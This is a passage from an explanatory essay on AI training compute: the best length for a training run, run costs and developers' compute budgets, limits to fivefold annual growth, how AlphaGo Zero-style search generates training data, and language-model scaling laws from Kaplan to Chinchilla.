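Starting slightly later raises the first factor at rate $g$ and shrinks the second at rate $1/(T-S)$. The two effects cancel when $T - S = 1/g$, and a run longer than that would have done more computation if it had started later. In 2022 performance per dollar was growing at about 0.28 per year, so the best run length was about 3.6 years.

Better algorithms make the best run length much shorter, because a developer who starts later can use a training method that gets more out of each operation, while one who has already started mostly can't switch. With the rate of algorithmic progress that Sevilla and colleagues assumed, the best length falls to 1.2 years. Rising budgets are another reason to wait, and reduce it to 6.5 months. They are a much weaker reason if the developer can add newly bought chips to a run in progress. An analysis of this case, added to the article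 in May 2026, gives 10.2 months.

Epoch AI has since updated the calculation for hardware and algorithms. It now assumes that algorithmic progress triples what developers get from each operation every year, and that performance per dollar grows 1.35 times a year:

$$\frac{1}{\ln 3 + \ln 1.35} = \frac{1}{1.10 + 0.30} \approx 0.71 \text{ years, or } 8.6 \text{ months}$$

The 90% interval for the best training run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from algorithms, which Epoch estimates improve between twofold and sixfold each year. The best length would be a year with a twofold improvement and less than six months with a sixfold one.

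The argument doesn't hold for a developer who rents a small part of a cloud company's chips. That developer does best to wait, then rent many chips for a short time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, but they take up whole data centres, so their choice is probably closer to an owner's. Breakdowns are another reason to avoid long runs. Meta's engineers reported that they couldn't train their OPT model on a cluster of 128 servers for more than a day or two without a failure that someone had to fix by hand.

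Epoch found that training runs for the five largest language models at any time have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. At that pace, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Run length is the least settled of the three factors. In the decomposition since 2018, it grows by a factor of 1.53 a year, but Epoch's figure of a fourfold increase over ten years amounts to only 1.15 a year. On the slower trend, the limit would be further off, and longer runs would have contributed much less to the growth in training compute so far.

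If runs stop getting longer and nothing else changes, fivefold growth in compute becomes growth of about 3.6 times a year.

### What a run costs

The cost of a training run depends heavily on how the chips are counted, since the developer still has them afterwards. Cottier and colleagues count only the value the chips lose during the run. They estimate that better hardware reduces a chip's value by about 28% a year. By this method, GPT-4 cost \$40 million in hardware and energy, while buying the cluster would have cost about \$800 million.

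They applied the same method to 41 frontier models. On average, chips made up 44% of the cost, the rest of the servers 29%, the network between servers 17% and energy 9%. Costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. With cloud rental prices instead, their cost estimates were about twice as high but grew at nearly the same rate, so the growth rate is more certain than the cost of any one model.

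Epoch AI's dashboard currently shows training costs growing 3.5 times a year and, since 2023, AI chip performance per dollar growing 1.49 times a year. Their product is 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in compute. On these figures, about three quarters of the recent growth in training compute (again in logarithms) comes from spending more money, and the rest from getting more compute per dollar.

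Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about \$1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth of 3.5 times a year from GPT-4 would put the cost closer to \$5 billion. The highest known cost is well below both. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch's cost estimates, puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about \$400 million. The middle of Epoch's ranges for chips, days and rental price gives a similar \$390 million for GPT-4.5, though the extremes run from \$130 million to \$1.2 billion. As with compute, the more expensive runs may be unpublished.

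### Compute budgets and experiments

Company budgets are easier to track than the cost of single runs, and they have grown very quickly. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent nearly \$7 billion on compute in 2024. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was reportedly \$16 billion, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that the company would spend \$50 billion in 2026. Anthropic spent \$7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as the year before, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments for future compute at roughly \$800 billion.

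With this money, developers expanded their computing capacity about as fast as training compute grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold in two years, from the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The other four leading developers each had between 0.6 and 1.6 million then.

Only a small part of this capacity goes into the training runs whose totals appear in Epoch's database. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. Of the half that goes to research and development, most doesn't go to final runs either. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of the final runs behind released models with what each developer spent on compute for research and development:

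| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | \$5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | \$216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | \$141 million | 22.6% |

The last two are Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they went public. MiniMax's higher share depends on a guess about one video model, without which it would be about 12%. These are shares of dollars spent, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often.

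Even so, earlier estimates were much lower. Cottier and colleagues had assumed that developing a model, including failed attempts, took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run. OpenAI's spending in 2024 was about ten times the cost of its final runs. The two ratios don't measure quite the same thing, because OpenAI's budget also covers basic research and models it never released. But the gap is large enough to suggest that the published totals leave out most of what developers spend on compute to make their models.

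Denain and Wu list synthetic data generation among the uses of the remaining 90%, alongside small-scale experiments that test training methods before the company commits to one. Those experiments are a search through possible designs, much like Neural Architecture Search in 2016, except that people choose many of the candidates. OpenAI's 2018 chart included the compute for every network tried in the 2016 search, whereas a total for GPT-4.5 covers only the run that produced the model. Developers may have shifted compute from final runs to experiments and data generation since 2024, and the usual growth figures would miss such a shift.

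### Carey's affordability forecast

Soon after OpenAI published its chart in 2018, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for such growth. Compute for the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (Carey's footnotes contain a small slip here. The correct figures are 1.05 to 1.28 years, which brings his deadlines forward by a few months.)

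He estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about \$10 million, including preparatory experiments. He assumed that a company could spend at most \$20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, and that the US government could spend at most \$200 billion, or 1% of GDP, the share it spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project. Within those limits, companies could sustain the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. Much cheaper specialised hardware might add another 3 or 4 years. The trend could therefore last at most 3.5 to 10 years, unless AI itself transformed the economy.

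The trend ended much sooner than that, and cost doesn't seem to have been the reason. Lyzhov estimated that keeping to it in 2021 would have cost at most \$1.5 billion, which the largest technology companies could easily have afforded. Carey had called his figures upper bounds and written that the trend might stop earlier if AI research turned out to be less useful than expected.

Carey's spending limits have held up less well. The most expensive known run still cost only about a fiftieth of his limit for companies, but OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is more than twice that limit. Epoch expects worldwide capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach \$1 trillion a year in 2026, five times what Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment. Companies have been willing to spend far more than he supposed, though they spread the money over many runs and customers.

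His basic point still holds. The 3.4-month doubling implied a run in July 2025 50,000 times as large as Grok 4's. If Grok 4 cost around \$400 million, that run would have cost some \$20 trillion, more than half of US GDP.

### Whether fivefold growth can last

Today's slower trend faces a similar but more distant limit. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Spending and hardware improvements roughly account for this rate. The big cloud companies have raised their capital spending by some 70% a year, and multiplying that 1.7-fold increase by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar gives about 2.5. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips.

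If the compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year while the total computing power of the world's chips grows 2.5-fold, other factors must supply the remaining twofold growth. Longer runs can contribute a factor of 1.4 a year until they reach the nine-month limit. The rest has to come from giving each run a larger share of the world's chips.

The world has enough chips to sustain the fivefold trend at first. If the trend continues, the largest run of late 2026 would take about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which 550,000 H100s could do in seven months at 40% utilisation. The world had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that stock grows 2.5-fold in a year, it will reach 50 million by the end of 2026, and the run would use about 1% of it.

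Three years later the same trend gives $5 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. A run of that size would need 56 million H100-equivalents for 8.6 months, or about 7% of the stock if it had kept growing 2.5-fold. No developer has the whole stock. OpenAI had 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025 and used about half of that for research and development. With the same share in 2029, it would have to put all its research compute into a single run for most of a year, leaving none for the kind of experiments that took 90% of its research spending in 2024.

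Leading developers can postpone this by taking over chips that other companies now use. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's tripled. In an Epoch AI example, the two largest developers start with a fifth of the world's compute and these growth rates continue. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's total.

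Spending would have to rise 3.4-fold a year for the total itself to grow fivefold a year at the current rate of improvement in chips. It would go from \$1 trillion in 2027 to more than \$11 trillion in 2029, about a tenth of the world's present output. Epoch considers even fourfold growth feasible at that stage only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. Money is already getting tighter for the companies that build the data centres. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the capital spending of the five biggest was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

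Chips and electricity may run short before money does. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and the hourly price of renting one rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, although it normally falls. Energy is a small part of the cost of a training run, but the largest runs' power draw has been roughly doubling every year. AI chips worldwide now draw tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state uses. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so most sites that will open before late 2028 are already planned or under construction.

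Those plans are ambitious, but they don't keep up with the trend. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. The largest site planned for the start of 2028, Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Measured from the 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in November 2026, the record would grow only about 2.2 times a year. Unless someone builds a larger site faster than usual, developers who want to stay on the fivefold trend will have to spread single runs over several data centres and send updates over much longer and slower links than those inside one building.

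## How search turns computation into training data

To search is to try many candidate moves, answers or designs and keep the ones that score best. It takes a lot of computation because the candidates multiply with every step. If a player has $b$ moves to choose from in each position and a game lasts $d$ moves, there are about $b^d$ ways to play it. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the paper that introduced DeepMind's first AlphaGo, put $b$ at about 35 and $d$ at about 80 for chess. For Go, their figures are 250 and 150:

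$$35^{80} \approx 10^{124} \qquad\qquad 250^{150} \approx 10^{360}$$

Faster chips barely help a program that checks every line of play in Go. With a million times more computation, it could look only two or three moves further ahead.

A practical search therefore has to skip almost all lines of play. It can stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead, and it can consider only a few promising moves in each position. Looking ten moves ahead in Go means examining about $10^{24}$ lines of play if the search considers all 250 moves in each position, but only about ten million if it considers the best five. Both shortcuts require a fast way to judge positions and moves. Chess programmers wrote rules for this by hand, but nobody managed to write good ones for Go. The best Go programs before AlphaGo reached the level of strong amateurs, and they judged a position largely by playing many quick,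 partly random games from it and averaging the results.

### The first AlphaGo started from human games

DeepMind's researchers trained neural networks to judge moves and positions. A policy network gave each legal move in a position a probability, and a value network estimated who would win. The policy network learned to predict human players' next moves from 30 million positions in games played on KGS, an online Go server, and it got 57% of them right. The researchers then had it play against earlier versions of itself and adjusted it to make the moves from games it won more likely. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games.

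When Silver and colleagues trained the value network on the human games, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share one result, so a whole game provides little more information than one independent example. To fix this, the researchers generated 30 million self-play games and trained the network on one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.23.

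The first AlphaGo already used computation to make up for a shortage of human examples. But its policy network generated the self-play games without search, which the program used only against real opponents. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. Against Fan Hui, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than IBM's Deep Blue had in its chess match against Garry Kasparov.

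The policy network trained only on human moves guided the search better than the one improved by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. This was presumably because people consider a wider range of moves.

### AlphaGo Zero's training loop

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program, also used search during training. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al.) describes a single network that takes in the board position $s$ and returns a probability for every move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of the winner, $v$, between −1 and +1. The network's parameters start random, so both outputs are useless at first.

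To choose a move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. Each simulation follows a path through the tree of moves explored so far. At every position on the path it takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, $P$ is the probability the network gave it, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. At first the simulations mostly follow the network's suggestions, because $P$ dominates. As a move's count $N$ rises, its bonus shrinks, and the search keeps choosing it only if the results are good. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the network evaluates it once, and the program adds it to the tree and updates the average for every move along the path.

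After 1,600 simulations, the program counts how often it tried each move, and the shares form a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. Suppose the network gave a move a probability of only 5%, but the simulations kept finding that it led to good positions, and 1,200 of them tried it. The move's new probability is 75%. The program picks its move from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and repeats the search for the other side, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner, $z$.

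Each position from the game becomes a training example with two targets, the search's probabilities and the game's result. Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises the network for misjudging the winner, the second for giving low probability to moves that the search favoured, and the third keeps the parameters small. The network learns to immediately suggest moves that the search took 1,600 evaluations to find. With these better suggestions, the next search of the same size finds better moves, which become the next training targets.

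Two things outside the network prevent the loop from training it on its own mistakes. The rules determine exactly which position follows each move, and every game has a real result. Even when the players are weak, the result is good evidence of who was ahead near the end of the game, so the network can learn to judge late positions first. Searches from earlier positions then use those judgments. DeepMind also tested the network after every 1,000 updates. The new version played 400 games against the best version so far and took over generating self-play games only if it won more than 55% of them.

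After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The researchers also trained a network identical to AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately, 54% against 49%, but the self-trained AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first day. In Nautilus' *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh explained that a program that only imitates people will miss strategies that no person has found.

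A longer run of 40 days, with a network about twice as deep, shows how much the network learned from search. The researchers rated the programs on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Playing its first choice without any search, the trained network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat Fan Hui using search on 176 GPUs. With search, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, so even after 40 days the search was still finding much better moves than the network did alone.

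### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), working in London, independently developed the same method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and called it expert iteration. The "expert" is a slow tree search, and the "apprentice" is a fast neural network that learns to imitate it. The apprentice then guides the expert's next search, which makes the expert stronger. In ordinary imitation learning, the expert is fixed, often a person, and limits how good the apprentice can get.

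They tested the method on Hex, a game in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board, here 9×9. Adding a trained network to a plain tree search made each search take twice as long, but the guided version won 97% of games against the plain one. When the plain search used the same extra time to run twice as many simulations, it won only 56% of games against the original. The final program won 75% of games against MoHex 1.0, a champion Hex program with hand-written rules for discarding bad moves, when both ran 10,000 simulations a move.

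Anthony and colleagues report that the program spends most of its running time making training examples, and that the result of each search takes up well under a kilobyte. A developer can therefore spread the searches over many machines, even if the connections between them are slow.

Expert iteration doesn't have to use a lot of computation, though. Anthony and colleagues estimated that AlphaGo Zero used about 100,000 times as much as their program.

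### Counting AlphaGo Zero's operations

The AlphaGo Zero paper gives almost all the figures needed to separate the compute for generating games from the compute for updating the network. In the three-day run the program played 4.9 million games with 1,600 simulations a move, and the developers updated the network on 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions. The average length of a game is missing. If it was 150 moves, the 2016 paper's figure for Go, and each simulation took one forward pass, choosing the moves took

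$$4.9 \times 10^{6} \times 150 \times 1{,}600 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{12} \text{ forward passes}$$

An update costs about as much as three forward passes for each position, so the updates took the equivalent of

$$700{,}000 \times 2{,}048 \times 3 \approx 4.3 \times 10^{9} \text{ forward passes}$$

Generating the games therefore took about 270 times as much computation as learning from them, or 99.6% of the total.

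The paper also describes the network in enough detail to convert this into FLOP. Nearly all the computation is in 38 layers. Each applies 256 filters, 3 points wide and 3 high, to 256 sets of numbers at each of the board's 361 points. That is $361 \times 9 \times 256 \times 256$, or 213 million, multiply-adds per layer, and about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP for a forward pass. The network in the 40-day run had 78 such layers.

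| | Three-day run | 40-day run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Batches of 2,048 positions | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| FLOP per forward pass | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{10}$ |
| FLOP to generate games | $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{23}$ |
| FLOP to update the network | $7.0 \times 10^{19}$ | $6.3 \times 10^{20}$ |
| Generating ÷ updating | 270 | 370 |

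These figures are rough. Games of 200 moves would raise the first ratio to about 365. Other details would lower it. The program keeps the useful part of its search tree after each move, so it needed fewer new simulations if the old ones count towards the 1,600. Simulations that reach the end of a game don't need the network at all. The test matches, 400 games for each of some 700 versions, would add about 6% to the self-play compute without producing any training examples. But the updates would take the larger share only if the count were wrong by a factor of several hundred.

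The search for each move took about 0.4 seconds, so playing 4.9 million games in three days required more than 1,100 searches running at once. The updates ran on 64 GPUs.

For the 40-day run, the total is about one and a half times OpenAI's estimate of $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, well within that estimate's stated margin of error. The updates alone come to $6.3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, within about 3% of the much smaller figure in Epoch AI's table of notable models, so Epoch's figure almost certainly leaves out the compute used to play the games.

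Counting the compute used to generate self-play games greatly changes the measured growth rate. OpenAI's estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero includes it. Compute for updates alone grew about 1,300-fold in the 61 months between the two systems, doubling every 5.9 months. Sevilla and colleagues found almost the same doubling time, 5.7 months, for ordinary systems since 2010. Two systems can't establish a trend, but between these two, generating games accounts for nearly all of the growth beyond the ordinary pace.

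Search took up most of the compute with or without human games to start from, so giving up human games doesn't explain why AlphaGo Zero needed so much. AlphaGo Master used essentially the same training loop as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from a network trained on human games and used hand-designed descriptions of the board. It still took about half as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which beat it by 89 games to 11.

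### Self-play without search, and search without self-play

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team video game Dota 2, learned by self-play but did no tree search, so it didn't examine hundreds of alternatives before each action. Looking ahead move by move is hard in Dota 2 because players see only part of the map and everyone acts at once. The program ran its network to choose each action, and training made actions more likely when higher rewards followed. It still searched in a loose sense, because it tried many ways of playing over many games.

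When a program learns from self-play without searching before each move, generating each example takes much less compute, as it did for DQN, and a larger share of the compute goes into updates. Running the game also takes compute, which can be substantial for a complicated video game. A developer can still use enormous amounts of compute by having the program play for longer. But the ratio of several hundred in AlphaGo Zero comes from the search before each move, not from self-play alone.

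Neural Architecture Search, by contrast, used a very large search and no self-play. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Zoph and Le of Google searched for a good design for an image classifier. One network, the controller, generated a design piece by piece. The system built the design, trained it on labelled photographs and measured its accuracy on photographs held back from training. The controller received that accuracy as its reward and gradually learned to produce better designs. The system trained 800 candidates at once on 800 GPUs.

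The search generated a kind of training data, 12,800 designs with a score for each, but only the controller learned from it. The candidates all learned from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with human labels. By OpenAI's count, each candidate went through the same 50,000 photographs 50 times. The search therefore multiplied the computation by the number of designs without adding any labelled photographs. It replaced some of the trial and error that engineers would otherwise have done, but it still relied on the photographs and their human labels.

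A learned guide also mattered less here than in Go. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) compared a learned search with picking designs at random, using equal computation. The learned search's design was more accurate by only a little over one percentage point. Random designs tend to work fairly well when engineers have chosen the range of options sensibly, unlike random moves in Go, which lose to any competent player.

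Architecture search soon needed far less compute. *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, describes a quick succession of methods that reduced the amount required. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) reported a search that took less than four hours on one GPU, whereas Zoph and Le's had taken three to four weeks on 800. Its best design had an error of 2.82% on CIFAR-10, against 3.65% for theirs. GPU time fell by a factor of at least 100,000, though the later GPU was faster and the two searches covered different sets of designs. Developers can use a lot of compute to explore a large search space, but they may later find a way to search it with much less.

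### Training longer to search less

Search can improve a program's play during a match as well as provide its training examples. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how far compute used for one of these purposes can replace compute used for the other. He used AlphaZero, which applies the same kind of loop to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). He trained about 200 networks of different sizes to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9.

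On the 9×9 board, ten times more training compute could replace about fifteen times more search during play, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training. His explanation for the near-even trade-off is that a search during play only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network for every position that might come up.

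This gives developers a reason to increase training compute that is unrelated to a shortage of data. Suppose training uses $T$ units of compute and all the searching a program will ever do in play uses $S$. Training ten times longer uses an extra $9T$ and saves $\tfrac{14}{15}S$, so it reduces total compute when $S$ is more than about ten times $T$. A program should therefore train longer and search less if it will play millions of games, and do the reverse if it will play a single important match.

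Jones also found that the compute needed for perfect play rose about sevenfold with each step up in board size. From 8×8 to 9×9, the number of orders in which stones can fill the board rises from $64!$ to $81!$, a factor of more than $10^{31}$. Compute grew far more slowly than the search space because the trained network avoids nearly all the extra possibilities. Perfect play on the 9×9 board took less than three hours of training on one graphics card.

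Strength also rose predictably with compute. Over most of the range, a program with twice its opponent's training compute won about two thirds of their games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar patterns in Connect Four and Pentago, two other small board games.

Those two games also provide some evidence that DeepMind could have used its compute better. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) fitted a formula for the best network size at each amount of training compute, and the networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much smaller than that. If the formula holds for Go, networks up to 100 times larger would have played better with the same training compute. Both programs also improved very little during a long final stretch of training. But Go is a much bigger game than the two used to fit the formula,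 and larger networks take longer to run, which matters when a program has limited time to choose a move. Even so, AlphaGo Zero could probably have reached the same strength with less than its record amount of compute.

### Early claims that computation would replace human input

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs over 70 years. Each time, he wrote, general methods using more computation had eventually beaten these programs. Deep Blue won at chess in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, when search and self-play succeeded. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use any amount of computation.

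Sutton's essay is about human knowledge that researchers build into programs by hand, though people sometimes read it as a prediction that computation will replace human data. His other examples are speech recognition and computer vision, and he credits the success in speech partly to learning from huge training sets, which people supplied. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui also relied on human data. It learned from 30 million positions from human games and used very little hand-written Go strategy.

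He also puts the causes in a different order from the explanation that search drove the growth in compute. In his account, computation gets cheaper anyway, and the methods that can use it win. This fits the decades when training compute grew about as fast as Moore's law. It explains less well the years after 2012, when developers increased training compute much faster than chips improved. Developers had to choose to pay for that increase, and methods such as expert iteration made the extra compute useful.

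Hwang made the claim about data earlier, in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), under the heading "Computational Power as Data Substitute". He pointed to three areas of research. In simulation learning, a robot arm practises on virtual objects before it handles real ones. In meta-learning, which includes architecture search, a program designs the network. The third area was self-play, with AlphaZero as his example. He expected that where these methods worked, the cost of computation would limit progress more than the cost of collecting data.

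Hwang limited his claim about data substitution to "certain domains" and wrote that meta-learning doesn't directly replace data, though it may reduce the amount a system needs. Self-play requires a task in which competition between two players produces the right examples, and a simulation helps only if it is close enough to the real problem. He thought a robot's physical surroundings would be easier to simulate than an ecosystem or the behaviour of a group of people. He considered robotics, financial and advertising markets, and military drones promising applications. He didn't offer data substitution as an explanation for the overall growth in training compute.

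### When the method works

The restrictions in Hwang's account amount to requiring the features that made Go such a good case: exact rules, simulation that takes little compute, and a clear score.

Silver and colleagues list what AlphaGo Zero received from its developers, starting with a complete set of rules. The program used them to work out the position after each move it considered. If the rules had been slightly wrong, a strong search would probably have made the problem worse, because it selects whatever scores best, including moves that score well only because of the error.

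A computer can simulate placing a stone on a board in almost no time. The three-day run examined roughly $10^{12}$ positions, and a robot that needed one second for each trial would take more than 30,000 years to match that. Hex is even easier to simulate than Go, which is one reason Jones chose it. He avoided chess, Go and shogi because minor rules such as castling make a fast simulator harder to write and more prone to bugs.

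Even in Go, scoring needed some care, because under the usual human rules the result isn't well defined if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with scoring rules that a program can apply to any final position, and used Chinese rules only for test and tournament games.

Few problems outside games are so convenient. In their blog post *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Each involves a huge number of possibilities, but in protein folding the simulation is slow and inexact, and checking an answer can take months in a laboratory. DeepMind later made a breakthrough in protein folding with AlphaFold, but that program learned mainly from protein structures that researchers had worked out by experiment.

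## Why larger language models needed more human text

After 2018 the largest training runs moved from games to language. Self-play had been productive in games because a program could use the rules to score its own results, but no such rules determine whether a paragraph is right. Language models could instead learn from the huge supply of text that people had put online over decades. GPT-3, for example, trained on existing text, so it didn't need search to generate training data.

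Developers kept raising compute anyway, largely because they could now predict what a larger run would give them before they paid for it.

### Forecasting a large run from small ones

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss is an average over the $n$ tokens of a test text,

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.3.

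Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. At the best model size for each compute budget, the loss $L$ followed a power law in the compute $C$, $L \propto C^{-0.05}$, so ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 0.89. A power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so a developer can train a series of models with little compute, draw the line through their losses and extend it to predict the loss of a model trained with a thousand times as much. Such formulas are called scaling laws.

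The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A very wide transformer with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48 layers. Developers could therefore enlarge the standard design, with little need for the kind of architecture search that Zoph and Le had run for image classifiers.

By this law, halving the loss takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times the compute. The return is poor but predictable, which matters because developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once. However, the law predicts only the loss, not which questions the larger model will be able to answer.

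### Bigger models or more text

A developer with a fixed budget still has to decide how to spend it. Because $C \approx 6ND$, doubling the number of parameters $N$ means halving the number of training tokens $D$. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learn more from each token, and they recommended putting most extra compute into size:

$$N \propto C^{0.73}, \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}$$

With ten times the compute, the model should be about 5.5 times as large and train on only 1.8 times as much text. If that had been right, compute could have grown fivefold a year while the text needed grew about 1.5-fold a year.

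Developers followed this advice for two years. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. Among later models, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion. Gopher was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, and Megatron-Turing on slightly fewer.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes within each. Very small models did badly because they had too few parameters to capture the patterns in the text, and very large ones because the budget ran out before they had trained on enough of it. The best size was in between and grew roughly as the square root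 of the budget. A second method, which compared training curves, gave nearly the same result.

Their third method fitted one formula to all the final losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the predicted loss of a model with $N$ parameters after training on $D$ tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain which word a writer will choose next. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The constants $A$ and $B$ set the size of these terms, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly each shrinks as the model or the dataset grows.

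The researchers tested their advice by training a new model, Chinchilla, with about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters and trained on more than four times as much text. The table shows the two terms for each model, calculated with a later and more accurate set of constants ($E = 1.817$, $A = 482$, $B = 2085$, $\alpha = 0.348$, $\beta = 0.366$):

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
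|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from too little text. Making a model 1% larger lowers the size term by about $\alpha$ percent, but at fixed compute it also means 1% less text, which raises the text term by about $\beta$ percent. At the best split these two changes cancel out:

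$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

For Chinchilla, both sides come to about 0.028. For Gopher, the right side is nearly three times the left. Because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are almost equal, $N$ and $D$ must grow at almost the same rate to stay balanced as compute grows. Compute is proportional to their product, so each grows roughly as the square root of compute.

A small difference in loss, 0.026, came with a clear difference in ability. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6% correctly and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. It also took less compute to run. But this was a single comparison between two large models, and Hoffmann and colleagues had no runs at intermediate sizes to check the formula.

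### What later studies corrected

Kaplan's and Hoffmann's teams had studied the same question using similar networks but reached different conclusions. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for every model, designed for a run of about 130 billion tokens, so the learning rate was still high when their shorter runs ended.

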